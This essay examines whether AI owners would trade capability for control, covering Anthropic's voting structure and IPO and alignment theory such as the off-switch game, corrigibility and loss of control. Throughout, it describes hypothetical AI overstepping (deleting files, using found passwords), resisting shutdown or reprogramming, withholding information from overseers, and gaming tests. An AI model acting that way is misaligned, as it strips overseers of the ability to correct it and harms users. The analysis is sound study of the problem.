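# Would the owners of advanced AI prefer systems they can control to systems that are more capable?

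## Who owns advanced AI and who votes on how it is built

A small number of companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the companies' owners make the final decision, within the law, about what kind of system to build. These owners include founders, investment funds, cloud-computing firms, employees and governments. They all want systems that do valuable work and, presumably, follow orders. People disagree about how much useful work the owners would give up for more reliable obedience.

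The choice between control and capability can arise in ordinary business. Suppose a company has trained two models but has enough computers to offer only one of them widely. Out of 100 office assignments, the more productive model finishes 90, but in five of those it oversteps its instructions, for example by deleting files that were in its way or using a password it happened to find. The more obedient model finishes 75 and always stays within its instructions. Customers would pay more for the productive model, but they would also be the ones who lost files.

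Capability is what a system can accomplish, measured by the tasks it completes and how well and cheaply it completes them. Controllability is the degree to which those in charge of a system can direct, monitor, correct and stop it. The productive model is more capable, and the obedient model is more controllable. Both are AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Control matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a person can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, while an agent has already acted. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Overstepping on five assignments in a hundred is far from that, but people fear the same tendency in a system they could no longer catch or switch off.

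An owner cannot measure either capability or controllability directly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe capability as "jagged" because leading systems do some difficult tasks well but fail at simpler ones. Controllability is harder to measure because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An owner comparing the two models would therefore know more about how they differ in capability than in controllability.

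There is also reason to expect control and capability to conflict. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) starts from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or dictate what they do. People delegate because the other party has more skill, better knowledge or cheaper time. Using those advantages means giving the other party some freedom of action, which it can use to do damage when its goals differ from yours. A model that asked permission before every step would be very easy to control but hardly worth paying for. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, instead told prospective investors that at Anthropic capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Both views can be true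 at different levels of control. A model that ignores its instructions is a poor product, but past some point extra supervision slows a good one down.

### Control for whose benefit

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what some person or group intends, so the term is of little use without specifying whose intentions. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone the system affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them.

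In one of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and the model also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he has a direct alignment problem, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The difference depends mostly on what Mark wants, since the software and the harm are the same in both cases.

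Direct and social alignment also call for different remedies. Direct alignment can fail when operators misjudge what they want or convey it badly, or when the system carries it out wrongly. In another of the paper's examples, someone leaves race out of the training data for a résumé screener, but the screener picks up correlates of race from names, addresses and schools. Better engineering helps with these failures, but it does not resolve a conflict of interest between an operator and everyone else. For such conflicts, Korinek and Balwit turn to social norms, laws, taxes and mandated impact assessments. They expect the creator of a system to work mainly on direct alignment, and say that social alignment "may be an afterthought".

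Owners who insist on controllable AI are asking for direct alignment. Whether this benefits the rest of the world depends on how the owners use the AI. A surveillance system that always follows orders is fully under control, but it could be disastrous for the people it watches.

The paper uses "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system. These are often different parties. For example, shareholders own Anthropic, its staff train Claude, and a law firm or a bank uses it. A model that obeyed only its owner would sometimes refuse the customer, but one that always obeyed the customer could embarrass or bankrupt its owner. Below, "control" means control by the owner unless otherwise stated.

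### What each kind of owner stands to gain and lose

Owners of AI capital are those with property or voting rights in AI models, the computers that run them, or AI companies. These owners have different interests.

More capable AI brings founders money and status, and they also get to steer a technology many of them consider the most important of their lifetimes. They can lose control to the AI itself or to other shareholders, and their legal arrangements deal mostly with the risk from shareholders.

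Venture funds and public shareholders can lose only what they paid, while their possible gain has no limit, which gives them a reason to favour capability. An accident matters to them to the extent that it lowers the share price. Large institutions' tendency to own shares across the whole market partly offsets this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would in effect index the whole AI sector. A fund in that position cares less which laboratory wins, and it also holds shares in the airlines, banks and hospitals that a runaway system might damage.

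Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic both as shareholders and as cloud suppliers. Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google nearly 14%, while no venture firm holds more than 5%. A close reading of Anthropic's prospectus in thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists spending commitments that include $111 billion to Google's cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. More capable models usually need more computing, so both firms profit from capability as suppliers even in years when their Anthropic shares do badly. They also have reason to fear a loss of control, since the system would be running in their data centres. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own Gemini models.

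Lenders have the most reason for caution, because a bondholder receives only the agreed interest and principal however capable the next model is. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt has traded at a yield of about 8.5%. This caution extends to bankruptcy but not to extinction, which creditors have no way to price. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, the stock and the bond perform identically. Some creditors also share shareholders' interest in growth, because Anthropic's convertible notes turn into shares. Google agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes and Broadcom, a chip company, $42 billion, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

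Employees with equity profit as other shareholders do, but they have leverage over the company that no other investor has, because they can quit. They are also the first to see models misbehave.

States own shares in AI companies mostly through investment funds. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reported in September 2025. Such stakes are small; GIC's is about 1%. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. The government would then collect half the profits and also answer to the people who would be harmed by accidents. That would bring it closer than any private owner to the social side of Korinek and Balwit's distinction, though only for the citizens of one country. States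 also have motives beyond dividends, because capable AI adds to military and economic strength, and a system that nobody controls threatens a government's authority as well as its citizens.

### Votes and profits in different hands

In the simplest kind of company, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so shareholders hold control rights, the power to decide what the company does, in proportion to their financial stake. The leading AI companies have largely abandoned this arrangement, and Anthropic has moved furthest from it.

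Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic has five classes of stock, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes their roles.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
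| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes, in a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

No shareholder votes on whether to release a model. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and managers choose between a more productive model and a more obedient one. Control therefore depends on Anthropic's board, which has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders have enough votes to decide the other three, so even a pension fund that bought every Class A share on the market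 could not elect a director they opposed.

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, which recruits them for expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

Each founder has one vote, and the majority directs the Class F share. If the founders cannot agree, the share is voted in proportion to all the other votes, which is the only case in which public investors might decide an outcome. The Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. A later amendment added Class F, with no expiry date. The drafting history does not show whether the founders wanted a second safeguard for the company's mission, as people who distrust markets will assume, or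 simply liked being in charge.

Anthropic's founders have a much larger share of the votes than of the company's value. After the listing, each founder owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carries 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the seven founders' Class A holdings carry about 11%, and the Class F vote brings their total to about 61% of ordinary votes. At the offer price, their combined shares and options are worth roughly 9% of the company's fully diluted value. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave them with about 2% but would not reduce their Class F vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors this vote does not depend on the founders' economic stake and will not be diluted.

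People with 61% of the votes and a small share of the profits lose little themselves when the company turns down money, and Anthropic warned buyers that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose. The same people could just as easily turn down money for a bad reason. The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Korinek and Balwit observe that even an operator who sincerely tries to carry out society's wishes becomes a dictator whenever the operator is mistaken about them. They think the risk is significant where no democratic process can correct the error. Neither the trust nor the Founder LLC is answerable to an electorate.

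The trust's majority of board seats may not be enough for it to win a dispute with the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the founders largely to run the company indefinitely. If this reading is right, the trust's majority lasts only as long as the founders and employees accept it. Almost all of the employees' Class E votes go to those who have pledged shares to charity, in proportion to their pledges. The trust's majority would matter more once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone. The board then splits into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which makes a hostile takeover slow.

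Many investors were willing to buy a share of Anthropic's profits without control of the company. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The company sold 956 million shares and the founders more than 23 million, and the stock closed its first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum on record. A private sale of non-voting stock to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and $1.5 trillion with every option counted. Axios had suggested in advance that the public-benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. That may have happened, since nobody can observe what the same company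 would have fetched with ordinary voting rights.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they would remain under human control (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safeguards can catch up. The voting structure lets the founders keep that promise even if public shareholders object, but those shareholders could not force them to keep it.

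A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since a reorganisation in October 2025, and the foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. The foundation began with about 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft, so here too its power over the board is far greater than its share of the profits. The founders have no special shares.

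OpenAI's earlier history suggests that a company's charter does not settle who controls it. In November 2023 its directors, who owed no duty to increase profits for shareholders, had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. Microsoft, venture investors and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return, and together they had the money and the workforce. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was back after five days and that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned.

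Anthropic's trust has a stronger legal position against investors, and the company has far more cash than OpenAI had then. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Commitments that large put pressure on a company to sell capable models, whether or not its suppliers have a vote.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, with about 61% of the votes, mostly through Class B shares with extra voting rights, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Anthropic's founders hold almost the same proportion of votes at their company, but Zuckerberg doesn't need to persuade six colleagues, and no trust appoints Meta's board. In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares that would have let him sell up to half his stake over time and keep control. Shareholders,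 including the California State Teachers' Retirement System, sued. On 23 November Meta agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues, which also delays a planned $60 billion share sale to help pay for AI, as CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reported. The trial begins on 19 April 2027.

The cost of AI partly explains why these structures keep appearing. Meta's internal forecasts suggest that it may have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. A founder who sold that many ordinary shares would eventually be outvoted, so a founder who wants to build the most capable systems and stay in control has to sell claims on the profits while keeping the votes. Predictions about what "owners" will prefer therefore need to specify which owners. Arguments about profit apply best to shareholders who cannot vote, while arguments about power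 apply to the founders and trustees who can.

There are four competing views on whether owners will choose control over capability. One is that owners will insist on control because they lose money when AI escapes it. Another is that owners and political rulers will accept weaker systems, even at a loss, to keep their power. A third is that competition will lead owners to choose capability, whatever they privately prefer, because those who hold out for control will fall behind rivals who don't. The fourth is that the preference hardly matters, because owners will lose control of their systems or gradually hand it over, even if they would rather keep it.

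## How alignment research describes the problem of control

An owner can control all the votes in an AI company and still fail to direct the systems it builds. Alignment researchers treat this as a principal-agent problem in which the agent is a machine. The machine may pursue something other than what a person or company wants, and the task is to make the two match.

The gap opens because developers have to turn what they want into something a computer can learn from. Often they write a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and train the system to score highly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It scored highly by spinning in circles around the targets without finishing the race. This is goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In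 goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing but the system learns the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of a system rewarded for picking up a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place at first, so the system learned to go there and ignored the coin when it later appeared elsewhere.

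Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) why a more capable machine might be harder to stop. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. It also gives the robot a reason to resist being reprogrammed to make tea, because it would then fetch less coffee.

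It is uncertain how well this reasoning describes existing systems. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the mathematical models behind it depend on concepts such as a system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in general-purpose AI. Some key models also assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way.

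### Limiting a system or shaping its goals

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. Such a system stays controllable, but a misaligned one might too if the safeguards around it are strong enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of control into two kinds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what a system can do. Developers might cut it off from the internet, deliberately make it less capable, or install tripwires that shut it down when it does something suspicious. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do, so that it has no reason to misuse its abilities.

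These methods have different drawbacks for an owner. Capability control removes abilities from the product, since an agent without internet access cannot book a flight. Motivation selection could in principle leave every ability intact, but an engineer can check that a cable is unplugged much more easily than that a system has the right goal.

Encyclopedia.pub, a reference site, describes capability control as a possible supplement to alignment that most researchers do not consider sufficient. Russell doubts that developers could seal a superintelligent machine behind a firewall, because nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to restraining a machine that has a reason to resist. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooler to fight the heat. They would rather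 build a machine that never has an incentive to resist. Their argument is strongest for machines that can outthink the people restraining them, and restraint may be good enough for weaker systems.

### The off-switch game

Russell suggested removing a machine's incentive to resist being switched off by making it unsure of its own goal. Its only purpose would be to realise human values, but it would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by observing people's choices. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would have evidence that its plan was bad, and therefore a reason to let itself be switched off.

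Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know whether the action is good for her.

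Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the average harm she prevents. The robot does better by its own objective if it leaves the off switch alone, so it doesn't need to be forced to do so.

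The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and also if the human makes mistakes. In the last column below, she decides wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
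| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 60% confident should defer to anyone with an error rate below 40%, while one that is 99% confident should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain expects to gain nothing by waiting, even for a human who never errs, whether or not its certainty is justified.

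Sometimes a machine should be designed so that its user can't switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident machine would use the same reasoning to stop a competent engineer from switching it off.

The paper's own model of human error is more realistic, because people in it go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

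Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The robot waits when the first term is larger. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human communicates her preferences first. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

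Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait for a person's decision but worse at choosing what to propose, so a designer cannot solve the problem of control by making it as uncertain as possible. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. They concluded that building systems that let people turn them off is likely to reduce the value of those systems, and that the problem will probably get harder as AI takes on more complex decisions.

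The game also leaves out the delay and staff time involved in asking a human. In the example, waiting gains 4. An owner who would lose more than 4 to delay and staff time has a reason to let the robot act without asking, even if the human's judgement is perfect.

### Machines that accept correction

The robot in the off-switch game has the right objective, the human's own good, and lacks only information about it. A year earlier, Soares and colleagues had argued that uncertainty does not help if programmers make a mistake in telling the machine how to interpret what it learns. In their example, programmers build a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction, leave it uncertain about what produces satisfaction, and plan to express dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The machine would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. If people tried to turn it off to stop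 it drugging them, it would still resist, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. Russell's proposal avoids this only if the machine treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that its definition of good is wrong, and designers would have to build in that response correctly in advance.

Soares and colleagues therefore looked for a more general property, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it creates.

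To study a small part of this, they imagined a machine with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. Any new machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

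A machine that did nothing would meet the first four requirements. The difficulty comes from the fifth, which is also the one customers pay for.

The obvious approach is to reward the machine for its work while the shutdown button is untouched and for shutting down once someone presses it, but unequal rewards give the machine a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the reward is 10 for the work and 3 for shutting down. A press would reduce the machine's reward by 7, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the reward for shutting down is 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and it might do so by behaving dangerously enough to alarm its programmers. If both rewards are 10, it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

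Keeping the two equal is hard, because the value of the work changes as the machine learns and acts. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had devised a correction that adjusts the shutdown reward to match what the machine would expect to get if the button were not pressed. Soares and colleagues examined a version of it and found two flaws. First, an indifferent machine will not give up anything, however little, to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not take even a moment to make the machinery obey the button.

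The second flaw is that the correction can give the machine an incentive to shut itself down whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected reward without a press would rise to 10, and the correction would give the machine 10 after a press as well.

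Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates their list and describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value, since people who disagree about ethics might still agree that a faulty system should accept repairs. Some leading AI companies have adopted corrigibility as a goal, according to *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, a page on the companion website to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and Yudkowsky expect corrigibility to become harder to train as AI gets smarter, because it has to carry over to new situations and levels of capability.

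### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied why an employer cannot write a contract that specifies what an employee should do in every situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones would cost too much, and a court could not verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. They regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, so a developer's job is to manage the gaps well.

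People cope with gaps in contracts partly because law and custom in effect add the missing terms. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is standing in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking things knocks the vase over. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not always work, because if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that AI systems will need some way to consult human norms outside their reward functions. Today's language models were trained on a great deal of text about vases and would probably avoid this one, but their training still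 has gaps in less familiar situations.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of what matters in a job, strong rewards for the measurable part can draw effort away from the rest. They suggested paying teachers a fixed salary because bonuses for test scores encourage teaching to the test. An AI owner is in a similar position, because task completion is easier to measure than obedience. Training a model hard to complete tasks could make it less controllable, even if nobody wanted that.

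When a contract has gaps, someone also needs the right to decide what happens in the cases it does not cover. One standard result is that this right should go to the party whose decisions in those cases have more effect on joint profit, and that sometimes the best arrangement is to sell the firm to the agent. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret "selling the firm" as giving a system the owner's full range of concerns. They do not propose that the system should own the company. A photo-tagging system, for example, might be rewarded partly for avoiding bad publicity. Read more literally, though, the result supports giving AI more authority as its decisions matter more.

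### The right to decide and the ability to decide

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Suppose a bank's directors may overrule any of the 10,000 lending decisions an AI system makes each day, but nobody at the bank can tell which ones are bad. The directors have formal authority, but the system has most of the real authority. Anthropic's founders have about 61% of the ordinary votes, but those votes give them real authority over Claude only to the extent that someone at the company understands what Claude is doing.

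In Aghion and Tirole's model, information turns formal authority into real authority. But if a manager knows enough to step in, an employee has less reason to investigate anything, because the manager may overrule the result. A manager can therefore sometimes get better work by staying uninformed, which makes a promise not to interfere credible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a highly strategic AI might respond as the employee does, and might also withhold information that would help people intervene. They call this speculative. Effort is not a burden to a trained model as it is to an employee, so the model may not investigate less. It would have a reason to withhold information, however, if it could better achieve its own objective when people know less.

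They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might serve as a test of how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from being overruled than a well aligned one. However, a system could learn to ask only about decisions where it had little to lose, so counting its questions would not be enough to judge its alignment.

### The alignment tax

Approvals, monitoring and extra training all add to what researchers call the alignment tax, which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defines as the additional time and other resources needed to ensure safety. Lost capability is also part of the tax. For the two office models described earlier, the tax is the difference between 90 finished assignments and 75, minus any harm the more productive model does on the five where it oversteps. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped to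 popularise the idea in a 2019 talk, in which he distinguished research that lowers the tax from efforts to get developers to accept it.

Whoever bears this tax gets something in return, and the tax can even be negative. In the off-switch game, waiting for a competent human raised the value of the robot's work from 2 to 6. The tax becomes a net loss for them when supervision sacrifices more value than it saves by preventing mistakes, or when those mistakes would have harmed other people instead. Finding that point in practice requires measurement.

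How high a safety tax developers can accept also depends on their rivals. Carlsmith describes a standard called "fully competitive safety", under which a careful developer could keep up with even an extremely incautious one. That would require a tax close to zero. He thinks the tax only needs to be low enough that nobody loses control, given the competitors that actually exist. He also wants people to keep open the option of giving up or delaying some of the benefits of superintelligent AI if there is no safe way to get them.

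### Active and passive loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control, found no consensus that policymakers could use, and proposed three degrees. Uuk and colleagues summarise these as deviation, which does little harm and is easy to stop; bounded loss of control, which does great harm but which people can still end; and strict loss of control, which does great harm and is hard to end. An agent deleting a customer's files is an example of deviation.

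The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do this, but researchers have concentrated on cases that nobody intended. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI, and then either the decisions become too fast, complex or opaque to oversee or people trust the system so much that they stop checking. The report links this trust to automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely complacently on automated recommendations. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

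An owner who suffers a passive loss of control keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. Nothing alerts the owner, and every step may have been profitable. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as loss of control, but he thinks they make an active loss easier. For example, an AI system can sabotage a company's computer security more easily if it already does most of the security work.

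There is more research on active loss than on passive loss, but even the evidence on active loss is weak. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control through power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. They found some evidence for most of the properties, but it came largely from artificial tests that may not predict behaviour in real use. The systems were a generation old when the review appeared, and several of the properties were becoming more pronounced.

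### Control by whom?

So far, "control" has meant that some human can direct or stop the machine. The off-switch game has a single human, and the shutdown button belongs to "the programmers". In a real company, the owner, the customer and the government might all want that power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly consider a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot defers to the customer in that case, but an owner might well prefer a different arrangement.

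The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks that this question has received too little attention. He describes a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers would take to represent AI, could instead represent the economic and political elite that AI will create. He asks who controls the people who control the AI, and warns that oligarchy or tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". For example, perfectly obedient AI would be very useful to someone planning a coup. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, which applies to political parties and school teachers as well as engineers. By that definition, citizens could lose control of their own affairs even while the AI did exactly what its owner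 asked.

A corrigible system favours whoever has the right to correct it. Corrigibility is therefore not neutral between people, though it may be neutral between moral views, as Nayebi hopes.

The usual reply is that someone has to be able to control AI before it makes sense to argue about who should. If nobody can stop a system, neither can an elected parliament, and dividing control rights fairly would have no effect. Carlsmith takes a similar position. He assumes it is good, on balance, for humans at least to know how to prevent AI from going rogue. He treats which kinds of human control are good or permissible as a separate question, and worries that people will not ask it seriously enough. He also thinks AI systems may well have interests that matter morally, in which case nearly all the techniques for controlling them raise disturbing ethical problems.

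The reply is right that democratic control of AI requires control of AI, but that doesn't mean the question of who should have that control can wait. The companies that develop reliable methods of control will probably be the first to use them, and an owner of obedient and very capable machines could use them to stop anyone else from gaining control. Engineers can reasonably solve their problem first if power remains divided enough for voters, courts or rivals to take some of it back later. But if the first owners could make their position permanent, people would need to settle who controls AI before the methods work.

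## The case that owners will insist on control because uncontrolled AI loses money

According to this view, a machine that ignores its owner is a defective product, and the market will treat it as one. Customers will stop buying it, insurers will charge more to cover the firms that use it, and shareholders will sell their stakes in the company that made it. Owners would therefore insist on control to protect their own money, even if they didn't care about humanity.

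The two office models described earlier show when this argument holds. Suppose each finished assignment is worth $100 to a customer. The obedient model finishes 75, worth $7,500. The productive model finishes 90, worth $9,000, minus the damage from the five in which it oversteps. If an overstep costs the customer more than $300 on average, the obedient model is the better purchase, even though it does a sixth less work. Deleting the wrong file could easily cost that much. If an overstep costs only $100, the productive model is the better purchase despite the damage.

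### What LeCun, Pinker and Andreessen argue

Three prominent critics of AI doom expect people to stay in control, each for different reasons. None of them relies mainly on customers.

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, expects competent designers to build in safeguards. In 2019 he argued with Stuart Russell about the robot that disables its off switch to fetch coffee, an exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun thought that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave out a way to add more later. He compared the worry to predicting deaths from cars without brakes, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" In 2023 he told the BBC, as Verdict reported,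 that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

LeCun's confidence is in future designs. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable "by design" and contrasts them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. At an event that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

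The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories of AI catastrophe refute themselves. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to include them. He also thinks nobody would build a machine with a single goal, because no complex technology works that way. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard", he wrote in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

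If Pinker is right about intelligence, a more capable model should also be better at doing what its owner meant. That is partly true of language models, which rarely take requests as literally as the machines in the stories do. But understanding an instruction is different from following it. A coding agent may correctly infer that its user wants working software and still write code that only passes the tests.

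In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker gives a separate, historical reason for optimism about safety. Around 1900, rich countries tolerated shocking numbers of deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to improve regulations and designs, and death rates fell by more than 95%. This history doesn't support relying on markets alone, because factory owners in 1900 also lost money when machines broke or killed trained workers, yet the machines stayed dangerous until other people intervened.

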